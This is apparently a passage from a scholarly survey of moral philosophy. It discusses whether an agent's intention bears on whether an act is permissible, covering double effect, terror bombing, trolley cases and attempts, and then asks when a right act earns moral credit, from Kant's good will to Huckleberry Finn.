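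- Scanlon holds that killing civilians can be permissible when the act brings a military advantage, but not when it works by spreading terror.

McMahan challenges Scanlon by imagining a government that surrenders automatically if public support for its war falls below a certain level. A bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to bring support below that level. He terrifies nobody, and the deaths lead directly to victory. McMahan asks why killing civilians could be justified when it accompanies a neutral step towards victory, but not when no such step is needed. Scanlon could reply that the deaths in this case cause the victory, whereas the tactical bomber's victims die as a side effect. McMahan doubts that this causal difference would matter much if intentions were irrelevant.

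He concludes cautiously that the most influential objections do not make it "rationally required" to give up the view that intention is relevant to permissibility. He concedes that he might not think to include this view if he were designing morality from scratch. But he argues that we "may well be required" to accept it if we want to keep many of our firmest moral beliefs, and that we should at least make every effort to find a defence before abandoning it. This argument will do little to persuade someone like Bennett, who is prepared to give up the belief about terrorism.

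### Bennett's bomber and the problem of closeness

All of this assumes that the terror bomber intends his victims to die, but Bennett argued that he need not. To frighten the government, he needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until it surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that if they had secretly been safe in deep shelters, his plan would have succeeded completely. So the bomber can say that he intended the civilians to seem dead and merely foresaw that they would die.

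The British philosopher Philippa Foot described a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. They have a stick of dynamite. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes the plea she imagined them making: "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces." If this excuse works, almost any killer can use it. Foot thought it ridiculous, and suggested that a harm very close to what we aim at counts as part of our aim. She admitted that it was hard to say how close the harm must be.

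*Plans and their Accomplishment* offers a simple reply to Bennett: the bomber makes the civilians seem dead *by* making them dead, so he does intend their deaths. It concedes that this reply won't answer more sophisticated cases. The reply also creates a difficulty for followers of Aquinas. McMahan imagines someone who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower. Aquinas's followers want to say that she intends to disable the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if the bomber makes people seem dead by killing them, she seems to disable her attacker by killing him, and so to intend his death. Foot's idea has the same difficulty, because the attacker's death is as close to his being disabled as the civilians' deaths are to their seeming dead.

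Chappell (2013), in *What Have I Done?*, denies that agents can decide what they intend. What counts as part of an intentional action depends on our ordinary shared understanding of that kind of action. Anyone who understands what bombing a city is knows that it involves killing people, so the bomber's private description is no excuse. This seems right about the bomber and the cavers. The view is less helpful where people disagree about how to describe an act, as they do about operations that save a pregnant woman but end the life of the fetus.

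Quinn instead changed the principle. In his version, an agent harms people through "direct" agency when he deliberately involves them in something because their involvement furthers his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. Quinn thought this needed a stronger justification than harming people indirectly. The terror bomber intends his bombs to strike the civilians, and they die as a result, so his agency is direct whether or not he also intends their deaths.

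Fischer and his co-authors tested Quinn's definition of direct agency with a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but finds Sam sitting there. Jack gets Sam to leave by making up a story about some music at the coffeehouse, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, violated his right not to be deceived, and contributed to his death, so his agency seems to be direct. But he is hardly like the terror bomber. Quinn might reply that Jack needed Sam only to be out of the library, which isn't what killed him. But the bomber could likewise reply that he needed the civilians only to seem dead, which isn't what killed them. Fischer and his co-authors conclude that Quinn still has to explain closeness.

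*Three Cheers for Double Effect* defends a version of Quinn's principle that applies only when the agent foresees the harm. It therefore doesn't apply to Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die. But McMahan found a different fault in Quinn's principle. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close his car windows, knowing that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal lightning strike, and lightning kills the uncle. In a second version, the man sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike, because he stands to inherit. Both men are direct agents under Quinn's basic definition, so the principle condemns the innocent request along with the greedy one. Quinn had restricted his principle to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. But asking one's uncle to close a window violates no right, so the restricted principle applies to neither request.

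McMahan therefore looked at what agents intend and believe. On his definition, someone who intends to affect a person is a direct agent if the intended effect is itself bad for that person. He is also a direct agent if he believes that the effect is bad for them under another description, or that it is enough to cause them a significant harm or a high probability of one. The greedy nephew is a direct agent because he intends to expose his uncle to danger. The innocent nephew is not, because he intends only that his uncle close the windows, and the risk is tiny. The terror bomber and the cavers are direct agents because they believe that what they intend to do to their victims will kill them.

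Direct agency can still be unobjectionable if the victim has consented, is guilty, or has a duty to accept the harm, as when a court summons someone for jury service.

This reply is the most successful, but traditional defenders would have to give up a good deal to accept it. The woman with the flame-thrower counts as a direct agent, so McMahan has to justify her act by the attacker's guilt and not, as Aquinas did, by her intention. The principle also creates only a presumption against direct agency, which sufficiently good results could outweigh, whereas Anscombe wanted an absolute prohibition.

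### Lies, insincere promises and discrimination

Some kinds of act seem to be defined partly by the intention behind them. Suppose two men borrow money and promise to repay it, one sincerely and the other intending not to. The second man later changes his mind, and both repay on time. The lender has heard the same words and got the same money back from each, but the second man wronged him when he made the promise. Lying, unlike acting on a stage, seems to require an intention to deceive. A landlord who sends an applicant a rejection letter because of her race discriminates against her, while one who sends her the same letter because the flat is already let does not.

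If these descriptions are right, intention sometimes makes an act wrong. Many critics of double effect would agree. McMahan (2009) gives the example of someone who has promised to act only with a certain intention and will break the promise by acting with any other. He thinks everybody accepts such special cases. Even a consequentialist could accept some, if she thinks an act done with a bad intention is a slightly worse event than the same act done with a good one.

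It is harder to get from these cases to the general view. Without the intention to deceive, a lie usually becomes a mistake or a joke, and there may be nothing left to object to, but the terror bomber's act kills the children whatever he intends. Intention is part of what makes lying the kind of wrong it is. Defenders of double effect need a further claim, that an intention can make an otherwise justified killing unjustified, and someone can accept the point about lying without accepting that claim.

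The examples may also depend less on intention than they seem to. A witness may lie in court knowing that nobody will believe him, so perhaps a lie requires only that the speaker assert what he thinks is false. A landlord whose rules exclude most applicants of one race may be discriminating without aiming to. Insincere promising is the clearest example, because a promise is insincere only if the speaker does not intend to keep it. Even there, one could say that the wrong is giving the lender an assurance that the speaker knows is worthless.

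Lying is a problem for Quinn's view that intention can only strengthen an objection based on a right that the act would violate anyway. McMahan points out that this view seems to leave no room for a right not to be lied to, since only intentional deception violates such a right.

The greedy nephew is better evidence for the general view than any of these acts. Asking someone to close a car window is not an act defined by an intention, and the chance of lightning is one in a million whatever the nephew hopes for. If it is wrong for him to send his uncle out, his intention alone makes it wrong. The same is true of the driver who hopes that a child will run out. A critic of double effect will answer that both men are wicked, but that the nephew's request was permissible and the driver did nothing worse than the other two.

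## The view that intention bears on the agent and not on permissibility

The critic's answer about the greedy nephew applies a view that Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have defended. On this view, intentions matter when we judge the person who acts, but a bad intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong because of features of the act and its circumstances, not because of the agent's reason for acting.

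Both allow exceptions, since an intention can affect what is likely to happen next and can bear on whether someone has made a promise. They deny only that intention generally counts against an act in its own right.

### Looking at the situation

Thomson imagined a doctor who has to ask a hospital official whether she may give a dying patient the lethal dose of morphine he has requested. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, quotes the official's reply that he can't answer until he knows what she would be aiming at. He says she may give the dose if she would be aiming only to relieve the patient's pain, but not if she would be aiming at his death. Thomson called this absurd, because the answer should depend on the patient's condition and wishes. The official is asked about the law, but Thomson thought the same about morality.

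Scanlon gives a similar example in Scanlon and Dancy. An air force commander asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions plant. The raid will kill some civilians, and their deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. It would be very odd for the prime minister to reply that the answer depends on whether the commander would intend to kill the civilians.

These examples suggest that someone who asks "may I do this?" should look at the situation rather than at her own aims. Scanlon supports this with the case of a promise I could profit by breaking. If I ask why I shouldn't break it, you would answer that I promised, not that I would be aiming at my own benefit. My selfishness is a fault in how I decide, but only because the promise already gave me a decisive reason to keep it. Holton sees a further attraction in the view. A pilot who wants the civilians dead surely can't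 make dropping his bombs permissible by telling himself that he will intend to destroy the factory instead.

Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He points out that defenders of double effect may find nothing odd in considering one's intentions, so the critics need to explain why it is odd without assuming that intentions are irrelevant. Scanlon expects the question "may I do this?" to have a yes or no answer, but a defender could say "yes, in order to end the war, but no, in order to kill the civilians".

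The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that we can explain the oddness without supposing that intentions are irrelevant. Perhaps asking about the commander's aims sounds odd because people who ask for advice usually haven't settled on their reasons, so the adviser assumes they will act on whatever reasons justify the act. The question would sound less strange if the commander had admitted that he chose the plant because of the houses next to it. The prime minister might well replace him, but it is not obvious that she should also call off the raid, so Scanlon's example still gives his view some support.

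### Holton's moral resolutions

Holton objects that people sometimes need to look at their own intentions to act well. Temptation distorts judgement, and resolutions protect us from reconsidering at the wrong moment. He cites a study in which dieters who planned to immediately freeze any leftovers lost more weight than those who had only the goal of losing weight. When dieters added "because I want to remain slim" to the plan, the benefit disappeared. Holton attributes this to their thinking about the reason, which led them to reconsider it and then find an excuse.

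He thinks that something similar happened when the Bush administration reopened the question of torture in 2002. Its lawyers decided that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injuries "such as death or organ failure". Anyone can invent a case in which torture seems justified, such as a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb. Officials who are frightened after an attack will therefore keep finding exceptions, and would do better to remember that they had resolved not to torture. A resolution is an intention, so people who rely on one are looking inward.

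Holton concedes that this does not make permissibility depend on intention, since a resolution may help us avoid wrong acts without being what makes them wrong. He therefore asks what a resolution against torture could say. A rule against causing pain or humiliation is too broad, because capture itself humiliates many prisoners, while a list of forbidden techniques is too narrow, because interrogators will invent new ones. Holton thinks only the word "torture" will do, and that it already refers to an intention, as "murder", "steal" and "defraud" do. On this view, changing the intention often changes the act, so we can't ask whether the *same* act would be permissible with a different intention.

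Many of our most useful moral words do refer to intentions, but a rule can pick out wrong acts by a feature that isn't the reason they are wrong. Holton also accepts that intentions will probably turn out to matter little to permissibility where we have no settled word of this kind, as in disputes about euthanasia and war. Those are the cases Thomson and Scanlon mostly discuss. Yet he thinks a prosecutor should charge Thomson's doctor with murder if she gave the drug purely for revenge. That is hard to reconcile with his concession, because the two sides disagree partly about whether killing a patient who desperately wants the drug is murder.

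### Acting permissibly with a bad intention

Thomson's second argument relies on our judgements about cases. Suppose that General Eisenhower had sent American troops to the beaches of occupied France to get many of them killed. She thought that if this intention did not make the plan any worse, it would have given nobody a reason to cancel the invasion.

Kamm (2025) gives a more extreme example in *Intention and Genocide*. A country can defend itself only by setting off a bomb that will kill unjust enemy combatants and a proportionate number of civilians. The soldiers responsible are too lazy to do it. Then they learn that the civilian deaths would eliminate a large part of an ethnic group they want to destroy, and they set off the bomb for that reason alone. Kamm thinks their act is permissible, because everything that justifies the bombing is still true. She accepts that the Genocide Convention,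 which defines genocide partly by intent, implies that they have committed a crime, and she proposes changing the Convention. Many people will think it more reasonable to reject her view of intention.

Kamm allows that a bad intention may make an act more seriously wrong if the act is already wrong for another reason. If so, it is unclear why a bad intention could never make a barely permissible act wrong.

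In *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, Liao (2012) argues that the cases offered by Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon contain confounding factors, and that intentions can be relevant to permissibility in cases without them. A confounding factor is something else about the case that could explain our verdict. For example, Holton suggests that the liberation of Europe might be important enough to outweigh a genuine objection to what Eisenhower intended, and adds that the invasion was not only Eisenhower's project. He also thinks that the hospital should change the roster so that a compassionate doctor gives the drug, if it can easily do so.

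Kamm removes one possible confounding factor, the soldiers' duty to defend their country. She supposes that setting off the bomb takes more effort than duty requires, and still thinks they may do it, although they deserve no admiration. She also describes a bystander who sees someone attacking an innocent person. Intervening would be risky, so he has no duty to do it. He intervenes only because he recognises the attacker as an enemy he wants to injure. It is hard to believe that he ought to have walked on.

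But a defender of double effect could still say that saving the innocent person outweighs the objection to the bystander's intention. To exclude this reply, we would need a case in which the good an act does barely justifies the harm. Few people have confident intuitions about such cases.

Thomson also argued that we may encourage some acts even if the agent's intentions are bad. We could surely encourage the doctor to give the dying patient his drug. If encouraging an impermissible act is always impermissible, then the doctor may give it. Walen (2004) examines this argument in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*. As the title indicates, a defender of double effect can answer that we may sometimes encourage an impermissible act.

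### Organs and a runaway trolley

Some cases seem to support the view that intention matters to permissibility, and in Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon admits that he found them persuasive. In one, a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient with a more advanced illness or five others. Everyone agrees that the doctors may give it to the five. In another, one patient needs the drug and five need organ transplants. If the doctors let him die, they can use his organs to save the five. Everyone Scanlon discussed this case with thought it would be wrong to let him die. Yet in both cases the doctors withhold the same drug from one patient, and five survive who would otherwise die.

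The obvious explanation is that the doctors foresee the patient's death in the first case and intend it in the second. Scanlon offers a different one. He thinks an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One such principle requires us to save people when we easily can, with some exceptions, including when five others need the same drug. But the usefulness of a patient's organs doesn't justify an exception, because we each have a special claim over our own bodies. The doctors in the second case therefore still have a duty to treat the patient, and they would violate it whether they withheld the drug to get his organs or because they couldn't be bothered to fetch it.

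Scanlon explains terror bombing in the same way. The wartime exception for attacks on military objectives does not cover killing civilians to demoralise the public. A raid on a munitions plant that also happens to demoralise the public is permissible if it would be permissible without that effect.

Thomson's Loop case challenges the rule against harming people as a means. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone can switch it to a side track where it will hit one person. Most people think switching it is permissible. In the Loop case, the side track loops back towards the five from the other side, so the trolley would still hit them if the one person's body did not stop it. Switching the trolley still seems permissible, even though it appears to use the one as a means, since the five are saved only because the trolley hits him.

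Kamm has questioned whether someone who acts *because* an act will have an effect must be acting *in order to* bring it about. Her 2025 paper illustrates the difference with a bombing raid on a military facility that is worth carrying out only because the local community, grieving for dead civilians, won't quickly rebuild the facility. The bombers count on these deaths but need not intend them. Kamm tests whether they do by asking what the bombers would do if the civilians survived. If the bombers would not take even an easy and safe extra step to kill them, they did not intend the deaths.

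Similarly, someone who switches the trolley might be unwilling to drag the man back onto the track if he escaped. Switching the trolley moves it away from the five, and the collision only keeps it from coming back. By contrast, withholding the drug from the organ donor helps the other five only through his death. If this is right, defenders of double effect can accept the usual verdict on the Loop case, though Kamm isn't one of them.

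The Loop case is also difficult for Scanlon. He would like to say that, apart from cases such as self-defence, the benefits to others of a person's being killed or injured cannot justify an exception to the rule against killing. But the five in the Loop benefit from the trolley's hitting the man. Scanlon concedes that any defensible version of his constraint may have to be weaker and more complex.

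### Guiding a choice and appraising it

If intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, we need to explain why so many people have thought otherwise. Thomson thought they confuse judging an act with judging a person. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a person who harms someone as a means isn't clearly worse than one who is prepared to cause the same harm as a side effect. If she isn't worse, confusing the two kinds of judgement would not lead anyone to believe in double effect.

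Scanlon explains this as a confusion between two ways of using a moral principle. We can use it to guide a choice, by asking which considerations count decisively for or against an act. We can also use it to appraise how someone made a choice, by asking whether she gave those considerations the right weight. The terror bomber reasons badly, because he thinks that demoralising the public justifies killing civilians. According to Scanlon, the bomber's reasoning is bad because nothing justified the bombing, so it is a mistake to conclude that the bad reasoning makes the bombing wrong.

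*Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) discusses two new bombers that Lippert-Rasmussen used to test this explanation. The altruistic terror bomber would make money from his raid, but he ignores this and kills civilians only to end the war and reduce the total number of civilian deaths. The selfish tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory purely for money and does not care about the civilians nearby. The selfish bomber seems to deliberate worse, but the doctrine of double effect counts against the altruistic one, since only he intends the deaths. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the doctrine's supporters are not confusing bad deliberation with impermissibility.

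This is a good objection to Scanlon's explanation, though he could reply that the confusion is about one fault, treating deaths as an advantage, and not about how well someone deliberates overall. Markoč also doubts that the defenders are confused. They can distinguish guidance from appraisal and still believe there are reasons against acting with certain aims.

Wołk concludes that Scanlon's criticism is valid, but only against an absolutist version of double effect, according to which it is always wrong to aim at the death of an innocent person. None of the critics of Scanlon whom Wołk considers defends this version. Wołk is right that Scanlon's 2008 book defines the doctrine this way, but the criticism seems to apply more widely. It would be just as odd for the prime minister to ask about the commander's intentions if they made only some difference to whether the raid was permissible.

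Wołk also notes that double effect appears in professional codes. The American Medical Association's guidance accepts pain relief that may hasten death if the goal is to relieve suffering and not to cause death. Markoč cites interviews with 18 Australian palliative care specialists, who widely agreed that a doctor may give lethal drugs only with the intention of relieving the patient's anguish. The specialists may be mistaken, but Thomson can't assume that everyone will find her official's reply absurd.

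### The meaning of an act

Scanlon uses "meaning" for the significance an act has because of the agent's reasons for doing it. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, illustrates this with a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his restaurant meal because he feels like showing off. He does what he is required to do, since he owes the money, but he shows the owner no respect.

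Scanlon accepts that an agent's reasons sometimes affect permissibility too. They may help predict what the agent will do. If I break a promise in order to harm you, you have reason to worry about what I will do next. Reasons can also matter because other people rely on them. Someone who telephones a rich, sick relative presents himself as concerned about her health, and misleads her if he is interested only in her will. In one of Scanlon's earlier examples, I tell a close friend about my strategy for winning an election, not knowing that she plans to run for the same post. It would be wrong of her to let me go on. In his view, the basic wrong in such cases is misleading people or taking advantage of their false beliefs, and the intention matters because it makes those beliefs false.

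Lillehammer objects that we need no deeper explanation of why some acts are wrong. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in the preliminary round. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but I tell it just to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks anyone who understands what I am doing already knows why it is wrong.

According to *Intention and (Im)permissibility*, Scanlon has a general way of answering such objections. He replaces the bad intention with negligence and asks whether the act is still wrong. If I told the story without thinking about how much it would hurt you, I would still have done something wrong, but the wrong seems different and perhaps smaller. Lillehammer's example is more convincing than most, because humiliation hurts partly because someone meant it.

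Scanlon has another argument that intentions can't make acts impermissible. He thinks permissibility applies only to alternatives we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. This resembles Ross's argument that we cannot choose our motives, but Scanlon extends it to intentions. Lillehammer replies that when we choose a means to an end, we also have to judge that there is enough reason to take it. If having to make such a judgment prevents us from choosing our ends, it should also prevent us from choosing our means, and then hardly any action could be impermissible. Scanlon restricts his claim to our "ultimate" reasons, but Lillehammer finds no explanation of the restriction. The argument also seems wrong about the tyrant, who could give up his plan to torture the man he rescues.

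### Attempts

Attempted wrongs seem to strongly support the view that intention matters, because they often cause no harm. A man who buys rat poison to kill his wife acts wrongly in buying it, while someone who buys the same poison to kill rats does nothing wrong.

Scanlon compares the man to someone who buys poison for a neighbour, knowing that the neighbour will use it to kill his own wife. That would be wrong whatever the buyer intended, because he would be helping a murderer. The first man's purchase is wrong for the same reason, although the murderer he helps is himself. Markoč strengthens this reply with the case of a man who wants the poison for rats but foresees that he will probably use some of it to kill his wife. Buying it still seems wrong, even though he does not yet intend to kill her.

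This account implies that too many acts are wrong. If the murderer has to wake up early to reach the shop, waking up early also helps him commit the murder. Scanlon says that waking up early is permissible because the man could still abandon his plan, but he could also abandon it after buying the poison. Markoč discusses another difficulty. If a man has a duty to get rid of rats because they frighten his daughter, and poison is the only way to do it, he may be obliged to buy the poison even if he predicts that he will misuse it.

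The risk of harm cannot fully explain why attempts are wrong, because a man who shoots at an enemy's chest acts wrongly even if, unknown to him, the enemy is wearing a bulletproof vest. Judging acts by the agent's evidence helps explain this case. The gunman has every reason to expect his shot to kill, so firing is wrong on that standard, whether he shoots out of hatred or for target practice.

Thomson could not give this answer, because she thinks the actual facts settle what is permissible. She imagines Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and gives her what he believes is poison, but is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he acts permissibly. Saemi (2009), in *Intention and permissibility*, describes Scanlon's view as more moderate, because it requires that a good reason for the act be reasonably accessible to the agent. Alfred had no access to the fact that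 the substance would cure his wife, so Scanlon can say that he acted impermissibly. Scanlon could say the same about a husband who had the same evidence but gave her the substance out of indifference.

Suppose, finally, that someone sticks pins in a doll because he believes in voodoo and wants to kill his enemy. His evidence gives him no reason to expect any harm, so only his bad intention and foolish belief count against him. Saemi finds it strange to call this harmless act impermissible. If Saemi is right, intention alone cannot explain why the other attempts are wrong.

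### Options and performances

Saemi takes from Matthew Hanser a distinction between asking whether a *type* of act is permissible, such as driving to the shop, and asking whether someone acted permissibly on a particular occasion. Driving to the shop is normally permissible, but I act impermissibly if I drive there in my neighbour's car without asking. Hanser thinks that people act permissibly only if their own reasons justify what they do. So he can agree with Scanlon that the doctor's intention doesn't affect whether giving the drug is a permissible type of act, but add that she acts impermissibly if she gives it out of hatred. FitzPatrick's *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003) also uses the distinction between types and particular acts to answer the charge that double effect has absurd results.

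The two sides therefore disagree about whether permissibility is a verdict on the options open to an agent or on an action as the agent performs it. This disagreement is more than verbal, even though Thomson would agree that the doctor acts *badly*. Suppose that the doctor cannot stop wanting revenge and no colleague is available. She may give the patient the drug if permissibility is a verdict on her options, but if it is a verdict on what she would be doing, given her actual reasons, she may not, and the patient will have to go on suffering.

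## When a right act deserves moral credit

Philosophers disagree about whether the vengeful doctor may give her patient the drug, but hardly anyone thinks she deserves credit for giving it. Some think that to deserve credit, she would have to give it because doing so is right. Others think it would be enough to act because the patient is in pain and has asked for the drug, whatever she believes about right and wrong.

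### Kant on the good will

In *From Kant’s Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant claims that only a good will is good without qualification. Courage and cleverness can serve bad ends, and a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and more repulsive. A good will is a commitment to doing what morality requires, and it keeps its value even if bad luck defeats everything the person attempts. Kant compares it to a jewel that would "shine by its own light". He adds that the person must have used every means in her power, so a mere wish does not count.

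Kant asks why people do their duty in order to find out what a good will is committed to. Someone acts *from* duty, rather than merely conforming to it, if she does what duty requires because duty requires it. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even a child. The shopkeeper is charging honestly, but he does so for his own advantage, so his act only conforms to duty.

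A person's motive is harder to identify when they already want to do what duty requires. Kant describes a philanthropist who enjoys making others happy. He considers the man's kindness proper and worthy of praise and encouragement, but denies that it has moral worth. Kant then imagines that grief leaves the man unmoved by other people's troubles. If the man rouses himself to help someone simply from duty, Kant holds that his act has moral worth for the first time.

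Kant concludes that an act gets its worth from the principle on which the agent acts, which he calls a maxim, and not from the result the agent hopes for. He argues that other causes could have produced the same result without any rational will. A good harvest, for instance, can relieve hunger just as a philanthropist can. But a harvest cannot want to relieve hunger, so Kant's argument rules out only the relief itself as the source of the act's worth. The philanthropist's desire to relieve hunger could still be the source.

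Kant thinks that if we set aside inclinations and hoped-for results, only the idea of a law that holds for everyone is left to guide the will. His test is therefore to act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. Someone who considers borrowing money on a false promise can't will that everyone in difficulty should do the same, because then nobody would believe such promises. McCarty (2015) argues in *Duty and Moral Worth* that Kant discusses moral worth to reach this test. On this reading, Kant wants to know what principle a person acting from duty could be following, and he is not telling people to aim at moral worth in everything they do.

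### Why sympathy needs luck

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that a motive that isn't moral will sometimes lead to right acts but will often lead to wrong ones, so its agreement with the moral law is "contingent and precarious". The fearful shopkeeper, for example, is honest only while honesty is profitable.

Kant thought the same was true of sympathy. In a 1981 paper, Herman defended him with the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load outside an art museum and rushes to help. Helping is right if the stranger is an artist carrying her own painting, but the same desire to help would also lead the person to help a thief.

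Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, replies that few people want to help so indiscriminately. Someone may be glad to help a friend set up a computer but not to help her set off a nuclear bomb. A sympathetic person may also feel for the thief's victims. Isserow thinks the real worry is that nothing in a desire to help guarantees the right act.

But the motive of duty doesn't guarantee right action either. Thomas Hurka pointed out that a person determined to do her duty may believe that helping others matters more than protecting property, and so help the thief with a clear conscience. If sympathy leads to right action only by luck because it can go wrong, the same is true of a sense of duty, unless the person also knows what her duty is. Some of Kant's modern followers have therefore made knowledge part of their account.

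### The charge of coldness

Kant's example of the philanthropist has hurt his reputation, because it seems perverse that a man's kindness should gain moral worth only after he has stopped caring about people. The poet Friedrich Schiller joked that a follower of Kant should learn to hate his friends, so that his friendly acts towards them would be virtuous. In Michael Stocker's less extreme example, someone visits a friend in hospital solely because it is the right thing to do. Most people find this less admirable than visiting out of affection.

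Richard Henson answered in 1979 by distinguishing two kinds of praise. A soldier may get a good fitness report for being ready to fight, or a citation for what he did in battle. On the fitness-report model, a right act has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough on its own to produce the act, even if the agent also wanted to do it. On the battle-citation model, the agent must have acted from duty alone, as the grieving philanthropist did. Henson found the second model in the *Groundwork*. This model does not imply that people should hope to lose their sympathy, any more than a medal for bravery implies that soldiers should hope for a war. Never earning a battle citation, Herman writes, "need not be a fault."

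Herman thought, however, that neither model explains the role moral worth plays in Kant's argument. One difficulty with the fitness report model is that the motive of duty may be strong enough today only because nothing opposes it, and too weak tomorrow. Herman proposed that a right act has moral worth if duty is the agent's *primary* motive, the one she actually acts on, even if other motives are present. On this reading, sympathy didn't deprive the philanthropist's earlier good deeds of moral worth. They lacked it because he helped from inclination, without considering duty. Kant removes the sympathy to show him acting from duty.

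Herman also gave duty a role in acts that morality merely allows, such as going out to lunch. There, duty limits what people do from other motives, much as a wish to save money stops someone from buying an expensive car but does not make him want a car.

According to *Kant on duty in the groundwork*, Noa Latham objects that we can't make sense of someone who has several motives for an act but acts on only one. He concludes that Kant meant what he seems to say, that duty must be the only motive. But people do seem to act on only one of their motives. For example, a woman who enjoys walking may walk to the pharmacy only because her child is ill.

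Cureton and Hill, in *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, agree with Herman that a person can act from a good will while also being inclined to do the same thing. But for Kant, a good will can't rely on inclination, as it would if someone had a policy of helping others if and only if doing so was a duty and also served their own interests. Cureton and Hill also think a Kantian has reason to cultivate sympathy, since it counteracts worse inclinations, and that a person who feels nothing when innocent people suffer probably isn't committed to their happiness.

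These replies answer Schiller but are less successful against Stocker. The friend in hospital may not mind that her visitor has a sense of duty, but she would like affection to be the main reason for the visit. McCarty answers that Kant can admire an act of kindness for the virtue it shows while denying that it has moral worth in his special sense. This is consistent, but it means that Kant's "moral worth" covers only some of the credit people deserve for acting rightly.

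### Responding to what makes an act right

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) holds that an agent deserves credit for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right. She compares a shopkeeper who charges fair prices out of self-interest to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. The reader has picked an excellent novel for reasons unrelated to what makes it excellent, just as the shopkeeper charges fair prices for reasons unrelated to what makes them fair.

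This differs from saying that the agent must act *because the act is right*. Arpaly illustrates the difference with Ron, an extremist who believes that killing Jews is wrong but killing other people is not. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Killing her would be wrong, but not because she is Jewish. Ron deserves no moral credit, so wanting to do what is right is not enough to earn it.

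She adds that an agent deserves more credit the more strongly she cares about what is morally relevant. This gives her another explanation of Kant's philanthropist. Suppose one person goes on helping others through a severe depression, a second helps only when her own life is going well, and a third gives to charity on a whim because the phone rang and her credit card was next to the bed. All three may act for moral reasons, but the first evidently cares most. She deserves extra credit for how much she cares, which her depression reveals but doesn't increase. If she had been too depressed to help, we would have blamed her less than we would blame a cheerful person who didn't bother.

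Kant also praised a man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty. Arpaly is less impressed by him, because a man who has to force himself to help even in good times may be half-hearted about it. She allows that he may only appear cold, or may be working to become a better person, which would deserve praise.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a similar account, in which the agent's reasons for acting must coincide with the reasons why she ought to act. If saving a child from a fire is right because the child needs help and her life has value, those considerations must move the rescuer.

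Markovits argues that this account counts against utilitarianism. If the rescue is right because it produces more happiness than any alternative, hardly any rescuer would deserve credit, since hardly any thinks about that. A utilitarian might answer that the child's suffering is part of what makes the rescue right, and that the rescuer is certainly thinking about it. But one child's suffering doesn't show that saving her is better than everything else the rescuer could have done, so it is only part of the utilitarian's reason.

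### Knowing and caring that it is right

Paulina Sliwa defends the Kantian side with an example that Isserow discusses. Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to save him from great embarrassment. That is also what makes driving him right, so she acts for the right reason. But the only way to spare him embarrassment might have been to kill his ex-boyfriend. Sliwa argues that if Jean cared only about sparing her friend embarrassment, she did the right thing by luck, and her act has no moral worth.

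On Sliwa's account, a right act deserves moral credit only if the agent is moved by both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. The concern would lead Jean to refuse to commit murder even if nothing else could spare her friend embarrassment. The knowledge requirement answers Hurka's objection about the art thief, since nobody can know that helping a thief is right if it is wrong. It also seems to handle the case of Ron, whose belief about whether to kill Tamara is true but rests on a racist principle, so it hardly counts as knowledge.

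Johnson King takes the same side in *Trying to Act Rightly*. She holds that an agent earns credit for doing right only if she is moved by the rightness of the act. Being moved by the features that make it right is not enough, because someone can respond to those features without trying to do what is right. On her view, such a person does the right thing by accident, just as a cook who follows her taste may happen to make a dish that fits a diet she has never heard of.

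### Huckleberry Finn

The two accounts lead to different judgments of Huck in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Miss Watson, who owns Jim and has never harmed Huck. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to do it, but when the opportunity comes, he can't. He tells himself that he hasn't "the spunk of a rabbit" and gives up on being good.

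Huck does the right thing when he helps Jim, but he believes it is wrong. He therefore can't be acting from duty, and on Kant's view his act has no moral worth, however amiable. Sliwa's account gives the same result, because Huck doesn't know that he is doing right, and his concern to do right motivates him not to help. On Johnson King's account, Huck gets no credit for doing right because he isn't trying to do right.

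The right-reasons account gives a different answer, which depends on why Huck can't turn Jim in. Jonathan Bennett took him to be merely soft-hearted, a boy who cannot bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck deserves no credit if he acts from an instinct of this kind, like the tenderness people feel towards animals with big eyes. But on the reading she prefers, Huck keeps noticing things as he talks to Jim that show Jim to be a person like himself, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to him. He never concludes that his society is wrong about slavery. Still, he is reluctant to betray Jim largely because he has come to see him as a person, and that is the reason betraying him would be wrong. Markovits also thinks Huck deserves credit.

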